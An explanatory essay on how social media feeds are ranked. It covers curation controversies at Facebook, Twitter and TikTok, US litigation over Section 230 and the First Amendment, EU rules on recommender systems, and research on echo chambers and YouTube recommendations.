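In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported allegations about how curators chose stories for Facebook's "Trending Topics", a list of popular news that appeared beside the main feed. A former curator with conservative views said that "depending on who was on shift, things would be blacklisted or trending" (Reason, 2016). Others said managers had told them to "inject" stories that were not popular enough to qualify (The Washington Times, 2016).

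Senator John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation from Facebook. He was concerned, among other things, that Facebook could mislead users by describing its algorithm as objective, according to the committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About "Trending Topics" Bias Allegations*. Facebook's two-week investigation found no systematic political bias. However, SiliconANGLE's *Facebook responds to bias allegations* (2016) reported that the investigation could not rule out "isolated improper actions or unintentional bias".

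The company was investigating itself, and the curators' claims came from a handful of former workers, so neither account settles whether anyone suppressed conservative stories on purpose. But Facebook admitted that guidance in force before July 2015 had delayed or blocked topics that major news organisations were not covering, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions*. The rule applied to everyone, but it would disadvantage any movement whose stories began in small outlets, much like the little-known party in Phillips-Brown's example. Facebook also stopped using a list of ten websites to help choose topics and gave its editors clearer guidelines, according to Reuters' *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016).

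In August 2016 Facebook dismissed the curators of its Trending list and left more of the work to software. Within days the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly, as the Guardian and others reported. Removing the curators took their opinions out of the list, but it also meant that stories were checked less.

The main feed had no curators, and the important decisions there were about how much weight to give each kind of interaction. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described internal documents that gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction such as the angry face 5 points and a significant comment 30. The following month, Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*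 that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020.

No version of that formula referred to a party or an opinion. Weights of five and zero could both be defended as readings of "meaningful", so the word leaves the kind of gap that Phillips-Brown says outside values must fill. For more than a year after the 2019 finding, Facebook kept counting the angry reaction in a post's favour, even though it knew what the reaction tended to promote.

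In February 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, began testing feeds with less political content, saying that users had asked for this. In 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts users did not follow unless they opted in. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that the company would bring such posts back, and called the earlier policy "a pretty blunt approach". The cut applied to all parties, but Meta had to decide what counted as political, and its definition included "social issues" as well as elections. Reducing all political content also has a greater effect on people who want change than on people who are content with things as they are.

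Some ranking decisions were about particular people. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that Twitter "must be politically neutral" to deserve public trust. In February 2023 Schiffer and Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that engineers had multiplied the ranking of Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000, after a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl drew more views than Musk's. Musk denied that his posts had received more than their normal reach. If the report is right, Twitter abandoned equal treatment of its users, whether or not Musk had a political purpose.

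Manual promotion was more routine at TikTok. In January 2023 Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes that employees could "heat" a video, meaning push it into feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. An internal document put heated videos at 1 to 2 per cent of daily views. TikTok replied that it promoted only about 0.002 per cent of the videos in its main feed, to introduce celebrities and new creators. The two figures can both be true, because the first measures the share of views and the second the share of videos, and a few videos can attract a large share of the viewing.

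The most recent case concerns a system's training data. In January 2026 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, transferred the app's American service to a joint venture to comply with a US law that required it to sell the service or face a ban. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, while the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15 per cent each. The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and took charge of content moderation, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Tech Policy Press explained that one purpose of retraining was to remove controls designed to comply with China's content laws.

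Outsiders cannot easily tell what has changed. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a letter to the venture that it still licensed the algorithm from ByteDance. He asked whether it would retrain all or only parts of the recommendation system, and on which data. The government had earlier estimated that TikTok had two billion lines of code and that a full review would take three years. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded in July that the venture was revising the app's most important software, but based this on a letter from the venture's lawyer.

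Retraining can change what people see even if nobody adjusts the ranking weights, because the model learns different habits from different users. A political motive is therefore easier to suspect, even though it is harder to detect. Lin, a former technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, pointed out that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, is a major Republican donor. His politics are not evidence that TikTok's feed now favours his views, just as ByteDance being Chinese was not evidence that the feed had favoured Beijing. But Congress forced the sale partly because it feared what an owner could do with the ranking, and that fear would make little sense if TikTok only passed along what its users posted.

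## Does the law treat ranking as the platform's own speech?

American law has two rules that bear on this question, and they are in tension. Under the First Amendment, choosing and arranging other people's words can be speech, so the government may not dictate how a company does it. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, courts may not treat an online company as the publisher of what its users write. A platform invokes the First Amendment by arguing that the feed is its own work, and Section 230 by arguing that other people wrote the posts in it. Several courts have considered whether a platform can make both arguments about the same feed.

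### Two protections that do not depend on neutrality

The First Amendment rule was developed for newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The justices treated a newspaper's size and content as matters of editorial judgement. The paper did not have to show that it had been fair to the candidate, and the rule protects fiercely partisan newspapers as much as impartial ones.

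Congress passed Section 230 in response to two lawsuits about online forums. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it had no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy could be sued as a publisher, partly because it removed offensive posts. A company was therefore at less legal risk if it left everything up. Section 230 removed that incentive by providing that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second clause protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith.

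The statute does not remove this protection from a platform that favours one side, although American politicians have often claimed that it does. Its preamble describes the internet as a forum for diverse political discussion, but this is a finding and imposes no duty. A neutrality requirement would recreate the problem Prodigy faced, because a company that moderated its forums would again risk more lawsuits than one that did not.

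Section 230's definitions include services whose software can "filter", "pick", "choose" or "organize" content, as Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* pointed out to the Supreme Court in August 2026. Congress evidently expected protected companies to select content. That does not necessarily mean the law blocks every lawsuit about a selection, because the definition determines who can claim the protection but not which claims it covers.

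### Recommending terrorists' posts

*Force v. Facebook* (2019) became the leading case on ranking. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel, and their relatives, argued that Facebook had shown Hamas's posts to people likely to welcome them and had suggested like-minded users to one another as friends. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court covering New York, held that Section 230 barred the claims. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where material appears and who sees it, and that a company using software to make those decisions is still a publisher.

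The majority added that Facebook's algorithms treated Hamas's posts the same way as posts about any other subject. Courts thus brought a limited form of neutrality back into the law. A company loses Section 230's protection for content it helped to create or develop, and judges have tended to find that a tool that treats all content alike does not help to create or develop it. This test does not require that each political side get the same reach.

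Chief Judge Robert Katzmann disagreed about the recommendations. He argued that when Facebook suggests a friend or group, it tells a particular user that she will like that person or page, and that Facebook, not Hamas, wrote this message.

The Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in 2023. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of an American student killed in the 2015 Paris attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations of ISIS videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding and abetting ISIS. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies in *Taamneh*. Aiding and abetting requires conscious, culpable participation in a wrong, and the justices did not think that matching ISIS videos with likely viewers met that standard, since the same software did this for every video. The claims in *Gonzalez* failed for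 largely the same reason, so the Court declined to decide what Section 230 covers.

### *Moody* and the feeds it left out

The Court turned to the First Amendment a year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had restricted how platforms treated political candidates and news organisations. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws applied to. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage are expressive products, because the companies make choices about "what third-party speech to display and how to display it". Texas could not override those choices "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". On this view, the First Amendment protects platforms that aren't neutral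 and prevents states from forcing them to be. Three justices regarded that part as non-binding commentary.

The majority was thinking of feeds shaped by rules about content, such as Facebook's standards on hate speech and false health claims. In a footnote, it set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the opinion, raised the same doubt separately. She suggested that software that just gives users whatever it predicts they will like may not express any view held by the people who run the platform. She thought the same might be true if those people let an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

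Few large feeds fit the footnote exactly. X's ranking model learns from each user's history, but the company also sets the weights, lowers the scores of strangers' posts and hides posts that break its rules. It is easy to see an opinion in a rule against hateful posts, but much harder to say what opinion Twitter expressed in 2023 when it gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. The company chose that weight, and the choice had large effects on what people saw, but the First Amendment would protect it only if it expressed something.

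### Can a platform have it both ways?

Eight weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, used the decision against TikTok in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, who was ten, had died after imitating a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok placed in her For You feed, and her mother sued. The court noted that *Moody* treats a curated feed as the platform's own speech. Section 230 protects companies only from liability for information that somebody else provided. The court therefore concluded that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation, and acknowledged that this might depart from decisions such as *Force*.

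The ruling had limits. The court suggested that TikTok might have looked more like a store of other people's videos if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. The court also addressed the footnote in *Moody* by observing that TikTok's software used her age and other personal details as well as her behaviour. That distinction is thin, because using age to predict what a child will watch is different from applying an editorial standard. The court did not find TikTok liable but allowed the case to continue, and TikTok could still argue that it had not been negligent or that the First Amendment protected its recommendation.

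The fairness argument behind *Anderson* is that if platforms want a newspaper's freedom to choose what to publish, they should also accept its liability for those choices. A newspaper may decide which letters to print, but a person defamed in one of them can sue the newspaper.

Defenders of the platforms reply that Congress passed Section 230 to treat online companies differently from newspapers. Calvert (2026) argued in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that the constitutional and statutory protections belong to "two different realms of law". The Constitution limits what the government may do to a speaker, while the statute limits whose words a company can be sued over. An anthology is its editor's expression even though the poets wrote the poems. On Calvert's account, a platform can likewise have a right to arrange posts without becoming their author.

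This reply seems right about the logic of *Anderson*, because a finding that a feed is speech for one purpose doesn't determine who "provided" a video for another. But it is more convincing when the harm comes from a single post than when it comes from the arrangement of posts. Suppose a post in Dana's feed falsely accuses a landlord of fraud. The landlord is complaining about words that a user wrote. But if a teenager's feed shows her two hundred dieting videos in an evening, each harmless by itself, no user provided that sequence, and only the platform could have assembled it. *Anderson*, in which one dangerous video led to a death, is closer to the first example.

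In *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeals court ruled by three votes to two in July 2025 that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the platforms. Survivors and relatives had sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies after a gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online murdered ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. If ranking is publishing other people's content, Section 230 applies, and if it is the company's own speech, the First Amendment does. The majority described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", in a passage quoted in Goldman's *Social Media Services Aren’t Liable for Buffalo Mass-Shooting*. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025), a law firm's summary, placed the decision among a growing number that disagreed with *Anderson*.

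Treating ranking as the platform's own speech would not necessarily protect the platform from lawsuits. People can be sued for their own speech when it is defamatory or fraudulent, or incites imminent violence. A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 may therefore still have a case, although a claim that a feed gradually made someone more extreme would fit badly into any of those categories.

### Judges reconsider Section 230

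In April 2026, two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, called for a narrower reading of Section 230 in *Doe v. Meta*. Two women who lost their villages in the genocide of Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims had alleged that Facebook's algorithms were partly to blame. In separate concurrences, Judges Marsha Berzon and Ryan Nelson looked to the traditional meaning of "publisher". Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, whom Calvert quoted, thought both judges would leave algorithms tailored to individual users outside the statute's protection. This argument has some force, because a newspaper in 1996 printed the same front page for all its readers. But Calvert objected that old ideas of publishing are a poor guide to a law written for computer services.

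Concurrences do not bind other courts. The Ninth Circuit's precedent, *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), protects recommendations and notifications as tools for passing on what users write. The two women asked the full court to rehear their case, which Meta opposed, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*.

*Patterson* then reached New York's highest court, where the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) proposed a compromise. Section 230 would cover recommendation algorithms unless they contributed to the illegality by doing more than amplifying speech. The institute feared that excluding all such algorithms would greatly damage free speech online. Its rule would protect a company that merely showed a racist video to more people. The rule would be harder to apply to a feed that targeted the people most likely to act on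 the video, because that could count as amplification or as something more.

The court ruled for the companies on 23 November 2026, four to three, but mostly avoided Section 230. The unsigned majority opinion held that the gunman's crime was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their platforms. The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan because the complaints had not identified what was addictive about those services. A footnote limited the ruling to cases in which the platform allegedly harmed one person, who then harmed others.

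Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote for the companies, but her concurrence said the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products, according to Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026). She also had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. In her view, an earlier New York decision that applied Section 230 to "traditional editorial functions" did little to settle whether modern platforms perform such functions. The three dissenters would have let the claims against the largest companies proceed. They noted that the gunman had called himself an internet "addict" in his diary, according to WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). Four of the seven judges therefore appear to doubt that Section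 230 blocks every claim about how a platform is designed.

The ruling on causation may be the greater obstacle for anyone who blames a feed for political extremism. Halligan wrote that she knew of no case where a court had held that provocative content caused someone to commit a violent crime. She worried that liability would be almost unlimited if a correlation between social media use and one user's act were enough. Proving that a feed changed a particular person's views would be difficult even with good evidence of its average effect on thousands of people.

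### Claims about addictive design

Most current American lawsuits instead allege that social media companies have addicted young people, and nearly every state has filed one. Nevada's suits against Meta challenge endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, posts that vanish after 24 hours, visible like counts, and notifications. In April 2026 the Nevada Supreme Court let them proceed. It held that Section 230 did not apply because the state was challenging the design and not the content of any post, and that the First Amendment did not apply because the claims did not target content "or its curation". The highest court in Massachusetts also let that state's case continue, on 10 April according to *Massachusetts v. Meta* (2026) by WLF, a legal group that had supported Meta.

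In its petition, Meta objected that Nevada's court had treated its decisions as Meta's own to avoid Section 230, then held that the same decisions were not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. "Each conclusion is wrong, but both cannot be right," its lawyers wrote. Both could be right, because a company can be responsible for something that expresses nothing. A shop is responsible for its slippery floor, for example, and a court could see autoplay in the same way. Meta's better argument is that newspapers also choose how much to print and how to keep people reading, and that nobody may sue them for holding readers' attention.

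Courts now apply at least three tests under Section 230. The Second Circuit asks whether a claim attacks a publishing decision, including a decision about how to arrange content. The Fourth Circuit, in *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), asked whether liability would depend on something improper in the content the company published, and Massachusetts has adopted that approach. The Third Circuit asks whether the company is being sued over its own expression. The table applies each test to two invented lawsuits.

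| Test | "The feed recommended extremist videos that radicalised him" | "Endless scrolling kept her awake every night" |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing decision (*Force*) | Barred | Probably barred |
| Improper content (*Henderson*, Massachusetts) | Barred | Allowed |
| Platform's own expression (*Anderson*) | Allowed | Probably allowed |

Meta told the Supreme Court that eight courts were on its side of this disagreement and four were against it, including the Fourth Circuit. That is a litigant's count, and it obscures how the two groups differ. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit applied Section 230 to bar a survivor's suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalising the man who murdered nine worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. The courts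 disagree more about addictive design than about recommendations of harmful content, and *Anderson* is unusual among the recommendation cases.

Justice Kagan gave Meta until 10 August to file its Nevada petition, now numbered 26-185 (Supreme Court, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Eighth Judicial District Court of Nevada*, 2026). Later that month Meta filed a second petition, in the Massachusetts case, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). As of early December, there was no public report that the justices had accepted or refused the Nevada case. In May they refused Meta's appeal in a Vermont case, but that dispute was about whether Vermont's courts had jurisdiction, according to Fortune (2026). Even if the Court takes the Nevada case, it could rule on scrolling and notifications without deciding whose speech a ranked feed is.

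In August the Ninth Circuit refused to hear an early appeal by Meta in the national litigation over social media addiction. The court held that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not give a company immunity from being sued, Law360 reported in *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. A company with a winning argument may therefore have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers that argument.

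### California's limits on personalised feeds

California regulated ranking more directly in a 2024 law, SB 976, which generally bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions for things the user has asked for. A company may still remove or demote any content it dislikes, as long as it does not use the child's data to choose what the child sees next.

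NetChoice, the trade group that had brought *Moody*, challenged the law on behalf of its members. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected most of the challenge. It held that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so a trade group could not argue the point for all of them at once. But the court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, because that rule singled out a particular kind of content.

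Meta then challenged the law as it applied to its own feeds. A federal court refused to suspend the law, concluding that Meta was unlikely to show that its feeds are expressive. On 11 August 2026 the company asked for an injunction while it appealed, according to MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026). The court made its prediction before a full trial, and another court may see the matter differently.

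The ruling on California's law can be reconciled with *Moody*, even though both concern Facebook's feed. Texas tried to control which viewpoints Facebook could demote, while California restricts the use of personal data to predict what a child will watch. The ruling would be harder to combine with *Anderson*. If a personalised feed isn't the platform's speech, the Third Circuit loses its reason for denying Section 230 protection, which was that the platform's recommendations were its own speech.

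### The European Union regulates ranking without deciding whose speech it is

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, regulates ranking whether or not it counts as speech. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to use their terms and conditions to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems (the Act's term for ranking systems). They must state the most important criteria and why some matter more than others. The Act does not require them to publish the weights, so a company can comply while revealing far less than X did in August 2026.

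Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed is the familiar way to comply, but a list of the most popular videos in a country could also qualify. Articles 34 and 35 require the same companies to assess each year whether their systems create "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, and to reduce any they find. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

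Under European law, unlike Section 230, a platform's liability depends partly on whether it is neutral. A company that hosts users' posts is generally not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but it can lose this protection if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the EU's Court of Justice held that automatically recommending videos according to users' tastes was not enough to show that the company knew about particular illegal videos. A host must also act once it learns of illegal content, whereas Section 230 contains no such general duty.

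A Dutch case tested how easy it must be for users to choose a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered such feeds, but users had to look for them, and the apps went back to the personalised feed when people reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice directly accessible and to keep each user's chosen setting. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day for non-compliance, up to €5 million. The judge considered that repeatedly undoing people's choice interferes with their freedom to decide how they receive information. The order covered only users in the Netherlands, and Meta said it would appeal.

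In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to cover its recommender systems, including its switch to Grok-based ranking. The following month it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, much the same features that American states have challenged. TikTok could contest the finding. The Commission had to show that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks properly, but did not have to prove that the app had injured a particular person.

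## Do people mostly see views they already share?

The worry about echo chambers starts from the claim that people on platforms with ranked feeds mostly see views they already share. Researchers have tested this claim for more than a decade, largely with American data. Their answers differ, in large part because they counted different things.

### What to count

Suppose Dana supports rent control, and her friends share 50 articles about it in a week, 20 of which oppose it. Her feed shows her 20 of the 50, including 6 that oppose it. She opens 5, one of which opposes it. Opposing articles make up 40 per cent of what her friends shared, 30 per cent of what the feed showed her and 20 per cent of what she opened. A researcher who has only her clicks will find that 80 per cent of the articles she opened match her view, but cannot tell how much her friends, the feed and her own choices each contributed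 to that figure.

Those percentages describe one person. To compare two groups, many researchers use an isolation or segregation index that the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro introduced in 2011:

index = conservative share of the audience at the average site conservatives visit − conservative share of the audience at the average site liberals visit.

In a simple example, conservatives and liberals each make 100 visits to two news sites. Conservatives make 80 of theirs to the first site and 20 to the second, and liberals do the reverse. The average conservative visit is then to a site whose audience is 68 per cent conservative (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the average liberal visit is to one whose audience is 32 per cent conservative, so the index is 0.36. It would be 0 if both sides used the same sites in the same proportions, and 1 if they had no site in common. An index that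 looks low can still reflect quite lopsided audiences, since a split of 75 to 25 gives only 0.25.

The index measures which sites people read and doesn't account for the content of the articles. If a liberal site and a conservative site publish the same news agency report, their readers count as separated even though they read the same text.

### Facebook in 2014

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), a study by Facebook's own researchers, was the first attempt to measure all three stages. It covered six months from July 2014 and included 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning on their profiles. The researchers scored 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, by the average leaning of the people who shared each link. News shared mostly by the other side counted as "cross-cutting".

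| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if users saw a random selection of shared news | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of what their friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Further reduction from ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction from users' choice of links | 6% | 17% |

The last two rows are relative reductions, so ranking reduced the cross-cutting share for liberals from 24 per cent to between 22 and 23 per cent. A summary that the journal *Science* printed after the article conflicts with the text, giving larger figures of 15 per cent for ranking and 70 per cent for clicks. The researchers concluded that friendship networks mattered most, and that people's choices limited cross-cutting news more than ranking did. By their numbers, the second conclusion is true of conservatives but not of liberals.

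Christian Sandvig, a professor at the University of Michigan, criticised the comparison between ranking and choice in the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015). He argued that the two happen in sequence, because people choose from what the software has already selected. He likened the study to comparing the dangers of smoking and coal mining by examining miners who smoke.

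Sandvig also calculated that the sample covered only 4 per cent of Facebook's users, because few people state their politics and the researchers could interpret fewer than half of the answers. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the Facebook team put the figure at 25 per cent of active American adults. Both figures could be right, because the second counts only active adults. If the 10.1 million people in the sample were a quarter of that group, it numbered only about 40 million, and Sandvig noted that the study excluded anyone who logged in on fewer than four days a week or had never interacted with a hard news link. The team accepted that its data could not describe the whole American public.

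Sandvig's point about sequence undermines the headline comparison but not the ranking figures. For these users and that version of the software, ranking removed a little of the cross-cutting news their friends had shared.

### Browsing and search

In *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online. They found that readers were further apart politically when they reached articles through social media or search engines than when they went straight to a news site. But social media and search engines also exposed readers to more material from the side they liked less.

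These findings are compatible. A woman who opens only her usual centre-left newspaper may never see a conservative article. On social media she might read five strongly left-wing articles and one conservative one, which would move the average of what she reads to the left but also expose her to some conservative views. Neither effect applied to most of what people read, because most reading came from direct visits to the home pages of mainstream outlets.

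In *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed to on Google Search*, Robertson and colleagues (2023) separated what Google showed people from what they chose. Around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, about a thousand volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their search results and the pages they visited. In both years, the news sources they chose were less reliable and matched their party more closely than the sources in their search results. Search may be an easy case for the platform, though, because users type what they want, whereas a feed has to infer it.

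### Facebook again, one article at a time

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Facebook exercise on a far larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. The researchers found that segregation was high in the political news users could have seen, higher in what appeared in their feeds, and highest in what they engaged with. They also found a substantial body of news that only conservatives consumed, with no liberal equivalent. It included most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation.

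One of the researchers behind the 2015 study disputed the finding about ranking. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (Messing, 2023), he pointed out that segregation rose after ranking only when measured by website. When measured by individual link, it was much higher, but about the same before and after ranking. Websites such as YouTube carry both far-left and far-right material, so treating each as a single source makes a divided audience look mixed. If Facebook's software happened to favour links to other sites over links to YouTube, segregation measured by website would rise even if the mix of articles had not become more divided.

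Messing had worked at Facebook until January 2020 and had an earlier result to defend. But his argument relies on figures in the 2023 paper, whose authors warn that counting by website understates segregation. He also acknowledges that the average of zero combines opposing effects, because ranking slightly increased segregation in links that users and pages had posted and reduced it in links from Facebook groups. The comparison starts from what friends, pages and groups had already shared, so it misses any effect of Facebook's recommendations about whom to befriend and which groups to join.

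Green and colleagues (2025), in *Curation Bubbles*, note that almost all earlier research had scored whole outlets in this way. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, instead scored individual articles. They trained a large language model on experts' ratings and used it to score the slant of about a million articles that roughly 100 American outlets published in 2019. About 70 per cent of the variation in slant was between articles from the same outlet. On Facebook, the gap in slant between the average article Democrats read and the average article Republicans read was 89 per cent as large as the gap between a typical New York Times article and a typical Fox News one. Scoring every article by its outlet's average slant would have made the gap on Facebook look about a third smaller.

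The articles that appeared in people's feeds accounted for 83 per cent of that gap, which suggests that users were not mainly picking partisan stories from a balanced selection. But a feed reflects a person's friends and followed pages as well as ranking. The researchers roughly estimated that feeds that simply reflected what friends shared would still be at least 60 per cent as polarised as the real ones. Browsing that began at an outlet's home page was nearly as polarised as browsing on social media. On home pages the division came from people choosing different outlets, while on social media people also saw different articles from the same outlet.

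### YouTube's recommendations

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in 2018 that YouTube might have more power to radicalise people than almost anything else this century. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to include less of what it called borderline content. Most research since then has looked for the "rabbit hole" Tufekci described, in which each video leads to a more extreme one.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos did not become more common late in a viewing session or in longer sessions, as would be expected if recommendations were pulling people towards the extremes. Four sessions in five consisted of a single video. About 41 per cent of visits to far-right videos came from outside YouTube and 36 per cent from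 another YouTube video. However, the records did not include the recommendations that viewers ignored.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) draws on data from 1,181 Americans who let a browser extension record the recommendations YouTube displayed beside each video they watched in the second half of 2020. A small group, most of whom had high levels of racial or gender resentment, did nearly all the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels, which give discredited views a hearing. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Only 3 per cent of participants who did not already subscribe to such a channel watched a video from one after a recommendation. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, and even 3 per cent of YouTube's audience would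 be a great many people.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, seem to disagree. They ran a sock-puppet audit, a test with artificial accounts, in which 100,000 accounts each watched 30 seconds of 100 videos of one political leaning. The first recommendation on the home page matched the account's leaning 58 per cent of the time for "very left" accounts and 65.5 per cent for "very right" ones. Following the "up next" recommendations for 20 videos hardly changed how extreme the matching videos were. The average for very-right accounts went from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. But channels on the researchers' lists of conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic sources rose from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent of recommendations in the first ten steps, and 36 per cent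 of the accounts were recommended at least one.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared recommendations with the choices of real people. They used the viewing histories of 125 Americans, 93 of whom watched mostly far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but took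 longer to fade from the home page.

The two bot experiments disagree less than they appear to, because they use different baselines. Haroon and colleagues tested whether recommendations lean the same way as the viewer, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether they lean further than the viewer's own choices. If someone watches only very right-wing videos and two-thirds of YouTube's recommendations to him are very right-wing, the recommendations match his views but are more moderate than what he watches. Haroon and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since the first recommendation shifted by only 0.58 of a point for every point of slant in the videos an account had watched.

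Each design also has its own weakness. Few people have a viewing history as uniform as those of the artificial accounts. The real histories are more realistic, but they presumably include videos that YouTube recommended, so we can't use them to work out what the same person would have watched without recommendations. Chen and colleagues looked for extreme channels, so their 3 per cent figure is weak evidence about ordinary partisan news. All four studies relied on web browsers, mostly on desktop computers, while much of YouTube's audience uses the phone app.

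### Mixed diets and narrow ones

An average can hide a minority who get all their political news from their own side. If 10 people in a hundred do so and the other 90 get half of it there, the average is only 55 per cent. Nyhan and colleagues found something similar on Facebook in 2020, where like-minded sources supplied about half of what the median American user saw but more than three-quarters of what one user in five saw (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

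Studies usually find that only a minority of people have narrow news diets. Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen (2021) surveyed seven countries and estimated that around 5 per cent of people who read news online used only partisan sources from one side. In every country, they were outnumbered by people who read no online news at all. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* estimated that about 4 per cent of Americans had partisan-segregated news diets online and 17 per cent had them on television between 2016 and 2019. Online, adults of 55 and over were five times as likely as those under 25 to have a segregated right-leaning diet. A small minority can still include many people. In the panel study of YouTube, an estimated 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos in an average month.

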